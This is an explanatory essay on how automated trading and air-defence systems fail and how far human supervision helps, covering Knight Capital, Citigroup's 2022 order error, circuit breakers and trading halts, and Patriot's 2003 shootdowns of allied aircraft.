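Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost over $460 million in one morning because a technician had missed one computer, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted this settlement order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router, a program running on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a scheme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code to take part. Orders for the scheme carried a marker that switched this code on. Knight's programmers had reused the marker from an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had abandoned in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when a customer's order was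 complete, and nobody had tested the function since.

In late July, a technician copied the new code onto seven servers but missed the eighth. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept buying or selling for customers whose orders were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Its eventual loss was about $10 million for every minute the router ran.

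Knight's staff had 89 minutes in which they could have found the fault before any of this happened. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had stopped using the Power Peg function nine years earlier. But the firm hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

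Once the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account that was supposed to hold no more than $2 million. The monitoring screen didn't show that limit and gave no alarm. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so some of its figures were wrong. Because the account collected trades from several sources, nobody could quickly tell where the positions came from.

Knight left the router connected to the market while its technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too, and the losses grew faster.

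The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. They could have disconnected the router without diagnosing the fault. Doing so would have interrupted service to customers, but the router normally handled only about 1% of American share trading.

Knight had also received a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

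### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The Citigroup failure started on a bank holiday morning, when a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader typed 58 million into the wrong box, entering it as the number of units of a share index instead of as a sum in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

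The trader checked the total but looked at only one field, which should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down and the system had substituted minus one for the price, so the field showed minus 58 million, which looked like the sale the trader intended. Automation bias may have played a part, since other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

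At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Limits that nobody could override removed $248 billion of the order. The trader then clicked "OK" in a last window to confirm a sale of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

Further checks stopped another $7 billion, and the remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell in small pieces over the rest of the day. Within six seconds the program had produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't pass them on. When European share prices began to fall, people on that desk phoned colleagues and searched the news for the reason, not realising that the orders came from their own bank. Another monitoring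 team received only eight of the alerts because its system filtered out the rest. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07, on a screen showing the desk's overall risk. The screen should have shown a position roughly equivalent to owning $1.075 billion of shares. Instead it showed an $800 million bet on falling prices, and the figure was growing. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30, almost 14 minutes after selling began.

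By then the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A broad index of European shares had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, though the FCA wrote only that this "coincided" with the order. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the banking supervisor within the Bank of England, fined it another £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

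Automatic checks prevented most of the damage. Besides blocking orders at the start, they suspended $163 billion of sales already under way. The program's slow schedule also left time for a person to cancel most of what remained. But Citigroup had no limit in London on the total value of such an order. Its New York desk had used one since 2013, and according to the FCA, the same limit in London would have stopped the whole sale before it reached the market.

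### Who had time to act?

Only the last seconds of the futures collapse, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, were clearly too fast for human judgment. A person could have pressed a stop button in that time, but could not have worked out why the price was falling or whether stopping would help.

The fund group had more time to step in. Its program sold nearly half of its order in 13 minutes, while the previous order had taken more than five hours. Someone watching the program could have seen how fast it was selling without knowing anything about the rest of the market, and could have paused the sale or set a minimum price. It would have been harder to see how dangerous that pace was, because the extra trading volume that made the program speed up also made the market look busy.

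Knight's staff were on the loop, in the sense that they could have disconnected the router at any time in those 45 minutes. They spent the time trying to diagnose the problem instead, with a screen that showed them little. If Knight had decided beforehand to disconnect whenever that account passed a certain limit, staff could have acted within a minute or two and looked for the cause afterwards. At roughly $10 million a minute, that would have prevented most of the loss.

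Citigroup's trader could have stopped the mistaken order but approved it twice. The trader had time to read the warnings, because the program was going to spread the sale over the whole day and another minute's delay would have made almost no difference. But the warnings were badly designed. The trader could dismiss hundreds at once, and the one about the order's total value showed only that the figure was unavailable.

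Rivals' speed did not force any of these mistakes. The fund group was hedging its own shares and had previously sold the same kind of contract more slowly. Knight may have felt hurried, since regulators approved the exchange's new scheme only four weeks before it opened, but another technician could have checked the eighth server quickly. Automation made each minute of inattention far more expensive. A clerk who misread an order on an old trading floor could hardly have made 4 million trades before somebody questioned him.

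## What did circuit breakers and other trading checks achieve?

Exchanges and regulators have several ways of containing fast trading. The best known is the circuit breaker, a rule that pauses or limits trading when prices move too far too quickly. It can limit how far a price falls, but it cannot stop a bad order from arriving. Other checks block one firm's orders, cancel trades afterwards, or make it less profitable to be first.

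| Check | What it acts on | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Halts and price bands | Prices in a whole market or a single share | During a sharp move |
| Pre-trade limits and kill switches | One firm's orders | Before the orders trade, or once something looks wrong |
| Cancellation of erroneous trades | Trades at absurd prices | Afterwards |
| Speed bumps and batch auctions | The profit from being first | All the time |

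### American halts and price bands

The American market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in shares and share options for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither level stops trading from 3:25 p.m. onward, because the market closes at 4:00. A 20% fall ends trading for the day, whatever the time. If the index had closed at 6,000, the three levels would be 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

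Regulators reached these numbers by trial and error, as the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) recounts. The first version, approved in 1988 after the October 1987 crash, had its trigger set in Dow Jones index points, so as share prices rose, a smaller percentage fall was enough to stop trading. On 27 October 1997 trading stopped after a fall of only 4.5%, resumed half an hour later, and soon stopped again when the market fell further. Regulators then set the first level at 10%, which was too high to stop trading in the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow fell 9.2%. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020) describes a consensus afterwards that a halt would have been better. The present levels date from 2012.

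Individual shares have their own limits under a scheme called Limit Up/Limit Down, which the SEC approved in the same year. The scheme prevents a share from trading too far from its average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is 5% either way for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones, with wider limits for very cheap shares. If a large company's shares have averaged $25, they can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25.

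Suppose the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75. Under the LULD Plan, traders then have 15 seconds to buy all the shares offered at that price, unless the sellers withdraw their offers first. If any offers remain, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five.

According to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), shares reached one of these limits 97,195 times that year, but only 10,763 of those cases, or 11%, became pauses. Most pauses involved smaller companies, and the thousand or so largest together had fewer than one every two days. The bands therefore usually blocked trades without pausing trading, although the figures don't show how many of the blocked trades would have been mistakes.

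From 6 December 2026, American exchanges planned to trade through the night, when there are usually fewer buyers and sellers. The overnight limits are wider, at 20% for most shares, and reaching one doesn't trigger an automatic pause. Instead, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) lets the share's main exchange halt it for the rest of the night.

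### What a short pause can do

The five-second pause in futures trading during the 2010 crash stopped fast traders from passing contracts among themselves and gave other buyers' orders time to arrive. The price began to recover soon afterwards, but the fall might have ended then anyway, so this single case can't establish whether the pause stopped it.

FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee to the two American regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but warned that it might be too short if major news were moving the market. The warning seems right, because traders can return quickly if the price is obviously wrong, but they need longer to work out what a bank failure or an epidemic means for every company they trade.

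Britain's FCA studied more cases (Markets Media, *FCA: Analysis Of Circuit Breakers in the UK*, 2017). The London Stock Exchange halts trading in one of the hundred largest shares for five minutes if a trade would take place more than 3% from the last price, or more than 8% from the price in the last auction. It collects orders during the halt, then matches them in a single auction. The FCA started with 397 halts in the shares of 350 large companies between January 2014 and June 2015. It set aside those that followed news, came near the open or close, or involved a price rise, which left 51.

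Trading in the halted shares also largely stopped on rival exchanges, although it could have moved there. Prices were volatile in the first minute after trading resumed, and then spreads and the quantity of shares on offer soon returned to normal. While prices were falling, high-frequency traders bought more than they sold, and large investment banks did most of the selling. These events were milder than the 2010 crash, and most lasted several minutes or longer. The FCA did not compare them with similar falls that had no halt, so the halts may not have caused the recovery.

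### When only part of the market stops

Halts can cause trouble when they stop trading in one product but not in others that depend on it. On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a slump in Chinese shares, American share prices opened sharply lower and the price bands triggered 1,278 halts. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly exchange-traded funds, an average of more than three halts each.

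Such a fund normally trades close to the value of the shares it holds, because arbitrageurs buy the fund when it falls below that value and sell the shares. But nearly half of the underlying shares had not started trading on the New York Stock Exchange when the market opened. The exchange was opening its shares manually while it tried to make sense of unpredictable quotes, The Trade reported. Arbitrageurs therefore couldn't tell what a fund was worth or sell the shares to offset a purchase. If they bought the fund anyway, another pause might keep them from selling it. Mary Jo White, the SEC's chair, said some funds traded at sharp discounts to the value of their assets, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

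The late openings explain only part of this. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index also swung wildly, although every Nasdaq share had opened on time, and 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts, as InvestmentNews noted. But when a fund fell too far, the halts made it harder for arbitrageurs to correct the price.

Something similar may have happened to the pound on 7 October 2016. It fell about 9% against the dollar early in the Asian trading day, when few people in London or New York were at work, and then quickly recovered much of the loss. Most currency trading takes place directly between banks and trading firms in the spot market, which has no common circuit breaker. But the futures exchange in Chicago had one, which paused trading in sterling futures during the fall. Many programs in the spot market use the futures price to set their own quotes. When that price disappeared, some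 of them withdrew, so the pause, which was meant to steady the futures market, probably reduced the number of buyers in the spot market. A group of central bankers who investigated for the Bank for International Settlements thought the pause had contributed to the fall, but they found no single cause.

Cryptocurrency exchanges have no shared trading halt either. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, the price of bitcoin fell by more than a tenth, and within a day exchanges forcibly closed a record total of about $19 billion in bets made with borrowed money. A trader who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole $1,000 if the price falls 10%, so the exchange's program sells the bitcoin shortly before that point. The sale lowers the price, which brings the next trader closer to a forced sale.

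A halt across exchanges could have interrupted this chain and given traders time to add money. It might also have left exchanges holding debts that grew while nobody could sell. The tariff threat started the fall, and the exchanges close positions at a fixed level of loss whether a person or a program opened them, so AI isn't needed to explain the episode.

### Four halts in ten days

The American market-wide circuit breaker had its first real test under the 2012 rules in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. It halted trading four times, each time at the 7% level.

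| Date | Halt began (New York time) | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The times and closing figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by a group of exchanges advised by large trading and investment firms. Over 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading promptly in each halt. The options exchanges were slower and had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

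Staff at CME, the futures exchange, listened to a conference call with the other exchanges and halted trading manually when they heard that the circuit breaker had tripped. This took about a minute, during which roughly 4,400 contracts were traded.

Before three of the four halts, S&P 500 futures had already fallen by 5%, the most CME allowed overnight, so traders couldn't see how much further they would have fallen. CME later widened the limit to 7%. It now reopens its share-index futures five minutes before the shares themselves reopen, which gives traders a price to work from. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers*, which sets out the view of a large market maker, called for more coordination of this kind outside normal hours.

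It is less clear whether the halts calmed the market. On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which trading had halted. Circuit breakers aren't meant to prevent a fall that the news justifies, so the lower closes don't mean the halts failed. The working group pointed out that prices became steadier after trading resumed, and concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it.

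The SEC accepted that the halts appeared to have done no harm, but found the evidence inconclusive on whether they calmed the market. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left almost no earlier trading to compare with the trading afterwards. American share prices also usually swing most just after the opening and then settle, even without a halt. In some groups of shares, the swings grew after trading resumed.

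*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period. Prices swung more and spreads were wider immediately after the halts, but trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen most. The study concluded that the halts were stabilising overall. The World Federation of Exchanges also found that the halts had relieved pressure on the market, according to a statement from its research arm, WFE Research, but the federation's members run the exchanges that use these rules.

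### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Critics of circuit breakers worry that the prospect of a halt makes people sell sooner, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose the index is down 6% and trading will stop at 7%. An investor who would normally wait for more news risks being unable to sell while things get worse, so she sells some shares at once. Buyers face the same risk, so they will pay only a lower price. The index is then down 6.3%, and the next investor has even more reason to sell.

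In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) used a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a circuit breaker. Share prices were generally lower with the breaker. As the market approached the threshold for a halt, prices swung more sharply, large falls became more likely, and the chance of a halt rose at an increasing rate.

They then looked for the same pattern in trades of S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. This let them use the many days on which prices fell without triggering a halt, as Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market approached the threshold, prices swung more, further falls became more likely, and trading increased. The price swings also grew faster near the threshold.

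This fits the magnet effect but doesn't prove it. A market that has fallen 6% has usually had alarming news, which makes prices swing and people trade even where there is no breaker. Researchers can remove the breaker from the model while keeping the news the same, but they can't do that in the real market. The halts of March 2020 don't help much either, because the one on 16 March came a second after the opening, which left no time for a rush to sell shares during regular trading. The market slid towards the threshold over a couple of hours only on 18 March.

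In January 2016 China introduced a breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and ended trading for the day if it fell 7%. The market reached both levels on 4 January, the breaker's first day, and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then withdrew the breaker. After each pause, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. The model predicts that the rush to sell is strongest at such times.

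Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) quoted Zhu Bin, an analyst at a Shanghai brokerage, who called the breaker "an artificial interruption of the market correction" that might make the correction worse. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to larger swings. But Chinese investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a fall in the yuan, so the breaker wasn't the only cause.

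Limits on individual shares also provide some evidence. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined shares that rose to their maximum permitted price during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of that maximum was six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of its own circuit breaker. The result comes from a small group of shares and concerns a rush to buy rather than to sell.

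If the magnet effect is real, a badly placed threshold can be worse than none. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, advises setting the threshold well outside a market's normal swings, and wider in a volatile market like China's than in the United States. He would prefer regulators to look for direct signs that trading has broken down. He did not see such signs in the American data for March 2020. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a halt triggered by how violently prices are moving instead of how far they have fallen, and its model suggests this would weaken the magnet effect.

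South Korea's frequent trading halts may be a reason to set wider thresholds. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the country's exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes on 6 November 2026 after the main share index fell more than 8%, and that this was the tenth time that year it had used a circuit breaker. By comparison, the American market-wide breaker tripped on only five days between 1988 and 2020.

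### Stopping one firm's orders

Market-wide halts do little about a fault at one firm. Knight Capital's faulty program ran on a day when the market as a whole was nowhere near a halt. Pre-trade limits are better suited to such faults. Before an order leaves the firm, a program checks the order's size, its price and the firm's total position against limits that somebody set in advance, and blocks the order if it exceeds them. A kill switch acts after orders have gone out, cancelling all of a firm's outstanding orders and refusing new ones. Either a person or a preset limit can trigger it.

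Pre-trade limits can keep up with a fast trading program because they are also programs. People set them in calm conditions, so nobody has to notice a problem as it happens. At Citigroup in 2022, automatic limits helped keep sales to about 0.3% of a mistaken order, while warnings that the trader could dismiss stopped none of it. But a firm has to connect its limits to the right orders. Knight had a limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up, but nothing blocked further orders when the account exceeded that limit.

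Competition for speed also gives firms a reason to keep these checks short, because every check delays the order. Some American brokers used to let fast clients send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks, a practice known as naked access. The SEC banned it in 2010 with the rule it later enforced against Knight. Since every broker had to comply, none lost clients to a rival with fewer checks. The European Union went further in 2018 and required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch.

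### Cancelling trades afterwards

American exchanges can cancel trades made at clearly wrong prices. After the 2010 crash, they cancelled trades covering 5.5 million shares, IT Brew reported. The cancellations rescued small investors whose shares had sold for a cent.

Canceling trades afterward also created a risk for traders whose buying might have stopped the fall. A trader might buy shares normally worth $40 for $15 each during a crash, then limit his risk by selling the same number at $30 as the price recovers. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, he has sold shares he doesn't own and may have to buy them back at $40. A limit announced in advance would have reduced this risk for market makers deciding whether to stay in the market.

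Price bands work better because they block most such trades before they happen. Cancellation is still useful where the bands are wide or a halt reaches one market late, as happened with the options trades of March 2020. But it doesn't protect firms from mistakes made at ordinary prices, so Knight had to bear its own loss.

### Making speed less profitable

Halts, limits and cancellations leave the race for speed as it was. Speed bumps and batch auctions try to reduce the prize.

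The best-known speed bump belongs to IEX, an American exchange featured in *Flash Boys*. Incoming orders pass through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. The coil delays a market maker's cancellation as much as a sniper's order, so on its own it wouldn't change who wins a race. It helps customers who let IEX adjust their prices, because IEX's computers receive price changes from other exchanges without the delay and can reprice those customers' orders before a sniper's order gets through the coil.

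The batch auctions that Cramton and colleagues proposed remove the advantage of arriving first, because the exchange matches all the orders in a batch at one price. Suppose news makes a share worth £10.02 while a market maker is still offering it at £10.00. In ordinary trading, the first sniper to arrive pays £10.00 and gains 2p. In a batch auction, the market maker usually has time to cancel its offer. If it doesn't, several snipers' orders enter the same auction, and a sniper can beat the others only by offering more, which pushes the price towards £10.02. Being 10 millionths of a second faster matters only if the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second before the auction, which happens about one time in 10,000.

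There is much less evidence about how these designs perform than about the race they are meant to end. The 17% saving in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* was calculated, not measured on an exchange that had ended the races. Speed bumps have had mixed results. In 2015 a Canadian exchange, TSX Alpha, began to delay orders that traded against standing quotes but not the market makers' own orders. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues found that TSX Alpha's market makers benefited while trading became more expensive elsewhere, partly because the delay let those market makers withdraw quotes after seeing trades on other exchanges.

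Few exchanges have adopted either idea. Cboe, a large exchange company, runs frequent auctions in Europe alongside continuous trading, but Taiwan's stock exchange switched from matching orders every five seconds to continuous trading in 2020. The economists Eric Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim argue that exchanges have little reason to end the speed race because they earn much of their money selling fast connections and data to the traders competing on speed. If an exchange gave up this income for a better design that succeeded, its rivals might also copy the design.

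Some fast trading firms have objected too. In 2020 the SEC allowed IEX to offer an order that automatically moves to a safer price when a formula predicts that the market is about to shift. Citadel Securities, one of the largest market makers, sued, arguing that investors would try to trade at a displayed price and find it gone. A federal appeals court ruled for the SEC in 2022. The objection has some merit, since investors lose if quotes disappear whenever somebody tries to trade on them. The SEC itself rejected a Cboe plan in 2020 to delay only orders that trade against standing quotes, because Cboe had not shown that the different treatment was fair.

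### Who decides during a pause?

In its report on the 2010 crash, the SEC wrote that a pause gives traders time to rethink and time "for algorithms to reset their parameters", as quoted by IT Brew. Whether people or only programs can use a pause depends mainly on its length. Five seconds is enough only for programs. In the 15 seconds before a single share's trading pauses, a person could press a button but could hardly find out what was wrong. In five or 15 minutes, people at a trading firm can check their data, call colleagues and decide whether to switch a program back on or change its limits. They regain the decision about whether to trade at all, but the programs again choose each trade once the market reopens. Batch auctions wouldn't change this, since a tenth of a second is too short for a person to react.

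South Korea has a rule that comes closer to handing individual trades back to people. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reported that the exchange issued a "sidecar" order to curb program trading on 6 November 2026, shortly after the 20-minute halt ended. A sidecar holds up orders from trading programs for five minutes while other investors can keep trading.

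Trading halts solve one problem that firms can't solve alone. A market maker that pauses to think during a crash loses business to any rival that keeps trading, and if many pause at once, as they did in 2010, sellers can't find buyers. When the exchange halts trading for everyone, a firm can take 15 minutes to think without losing business to rivals, and no orders execute at prices as low as a cent during the halt.

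## Why may air defences fire without a human decision, and does supervision work?

A ship's crew cannot pause an incoming missile the way an exchange can halt trading while people work out what has gone wrong. Armed forces therefore let some air-defence systems fire on their own while a person watches. These systems have stopped missiles but have also shot down allied aircraft. Crews and pilots making their own firing decisions have made the same mistake, and in 1988 one such crew shot down an airliner.

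### How many seconds a crew has

The earth's curve limits how far away a ship's radar can detect a low-flying missile. The maximum distance in kilometres is about 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the radar's and the missile's heights in metres. With the radar at 20 metres and the missile at 5, that is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres.

The table compares a missile flying just under the speed of sound with one more than twice as fast. Suppose the interceptor averages 900 metres per second and has to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship. Suppose also that the crew needs 5 seconds to see whether the first shot missed before firing a second.

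| Seconds after the missile appears | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile reaches the ship | 92 | 35 |
| Last moment to fire a single shot | 70 | 23 |
| Last moment to fire and still have time for a second shot | 56 | 3 |

A practised crew facing the slower missile has time to check an identification and ask a question. To have two chances to shoot down the faster missile, a crew has to fire almost as soon as it appears. If several missiles arrive together, the crew also has to divide its attention among them.

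Guns leave even less time. The Phalanx gun is useful only in about the last 1.5 kilometres, which the slower missile crosses in 5 seconds and the faster one in 2. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile from Yemen that had come within about a mile. Somebody must have made the gun ready to fire before the missile got that close.

A navy can also gain time by raising the radar. By the same formula, a radar aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the low-flying missile from about 235 kilometres, which gives 13 minutes of warning at the slower speed. That is enough for people to deliberate, provided the aircraft is in the air and its radar can distinguish a small missile from the sea. The time available therefore depends on the defender's equipment as well as the attacker's missile.

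### What the automatic modes do

Phalanx has its own radar and computer. In automatic mode, it searches for fast objects approaching the ship, tracks them and fires at those it classifies as threats. Once the operator switches that mode on, their only remaining decision is whether to stop the gun.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects the ship's main radar to its missiles. Officers write rules in advance about a target's speed, height and direction. The crew chooses whether Aegis prepares a shot and waits for approval, or fires at anything that matches the rules unless somebody stops it. A careful captain can write narrow rules that cover, for example, only fast, low objects coming from an enemy coast.

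The US Army's Patriot, a land-based missile system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, so the operator is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is "on the loop". In either mode, the operator can abort the interceptor in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recounts that an engineer told him the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and a commander facing nuclear attack would accept a high risk of error. Patriot operates much lower, among friendly aircraft, where misidentification is far more likely.

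When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode. Engineers had included it because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. According to Hawley, engagements with these missiles are too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was very pleased with the results, although there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped.

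Ballistic missiles thus gave the Army a good reason to delegate. Its mistake, in Hawley's view, was to keep using the automatic mode without thinking hard about what else was in the sky. The mode also gave operators few chances to influence what the system did next.

### The cost of not firing: USS Stark

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles 70 seconds apart at the frigate USS Stark, which was patrolling the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the pilot had relied on his radar in the dark and apparently never saw the ship.

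The ship's crew had detected the aircraft but did not treat it as a threat. According to the timeline in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an officer noticed at 9:07 p.m. that it had changed course, and somebody called the captain but could not find him. At 9:08 the crew radioed the pilot to ask who he was. By then the pilot was firing his second missile, and the first had been in the air for over a minute. The crew then put the Phalanx in standby mode. A lookout reported a missile coming, but nobody told the officer in charge of combat.

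The captain, Glenn Brindel, said that the crew normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. The Gulf was full of such aircraft, and Iraq was not an enemy of the United States.

The Phalanx might not have saved the Stark even in automatic mode. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* noted that the crew had not turned the ship to a position from which the gun could fire at the missiles. The attack is better evidence that refusing or forgetting to fire can be as deadly as firing wrongly. If a crew gets its first clear warning only seconds before impact, it has no time to decide whether to fire.

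### Two allied aircraft in 2003

American Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Nine were ballistic missiles, and all nine engagements succeeded. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died. Hawley (2007) reports these figures in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* and gives the fratricide rate as 18% of engagements.

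That rate measures how often Patriot was wrong when it fired, not how often it fired at the many friendly aircraft that flew past. It is also based on only 11 cases, two of them errors, so the true long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 50%. Even so, two errors in a few weeks alarmed the Army.

Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals such as Patriot's. The rules allowed a battery to fire at such a missile in self-defence. The crew had less than 10 seconds to decide, and they fired.

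Commanders wanted another check before any further shots, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then a missile track appeared on the screens. The tactical director, the officer overseeing several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready and destroyed the F/A-18.

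Hawley's two accounts differ on what the system detected. In 2007 he wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In 2017 he wrote that radar interference had produced a false missile track where there was no object, and that the interceptor, using its own sensor to search for a missile, found the jet instead. If the later account is right, a careful check of the aircraft's identity would not have helped, because nobody at the consoles was looking at an aircraft, and someone would have had to doubt that the missile existed.

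An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, saying there was enough evidence to abort the shot after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Air Force, which controlled the airspace, then forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This restored human approval, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anybody to obtain it. Hawley thought the order had in effect taken Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the order's effect on defence against them was never tested.

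### Why the crews trusted the machine

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about what he called the operators' absolute trust in automation. The laboratory's team read the investigation files, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

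They traced the problem to decisions made years before the war. Engineers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without working out what that involved or whether people could do it. Tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. The developers did not fully fix the fault, and warnings about it did not reach the training courses or the crews' procedures.

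After 1991, Patriot units also learned a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Their training was mostly rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the most important positions. Crews passed their evaluations by performing the drills well, so they and their commanders believed they were ready for combat. The Army's own board called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

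Hawley had anticipated much of this. In 1992 he wrote a paper for the air-defence community on the known weaknesses of people who supervise automation, and he argued without success for caution with the automatic mode. After the shootdowns, one of the board's technical specialists told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

### What the Army fixed

Hawley's team recommended that the Army redesign the system and its chain of command so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and that it develop much more expert crews. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, agreed. It wanted operators to have more control over each engagement and to train on confusing scenarios with events they hadn't been told to expect.

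The Army rewrote the software and tested a new command post modelled on the control rooms of Aegis ships, because it no longer believed that two people in a van could manage these decisions. The changes had to give the people deciding a fuller picture of the sky without slowing them down, since a better picture that arrived after 10 seconds would have been useless in the Tornado case.

In a 2006 trial, the test unit completed its training events without reaching the required standard, and fratricides like those of 2003 were still far too common in simulations. Yet the request to release the new software to the Army included little about the crews' difficulties. Hawley thought that people in the programme tended to dismiss such problems as training matters for somebody to deal with later, and that nobody dealt with them afterwards.

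By 2017, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, had added checks before firing, and was teaching operators to question the system's classifications. But it had not lengthened training much, and it continued to move soldiers to other jobs before they became really proficient. Crews still made the same kinds of error when tests departed from the script.

### When is a supervised system fully automatic?

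Hawley concluded from this history that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". In automatic mode, the system fires unless the supervisor stops it, so supervision helps only if the supervisor can tell wrong shots from right ones.

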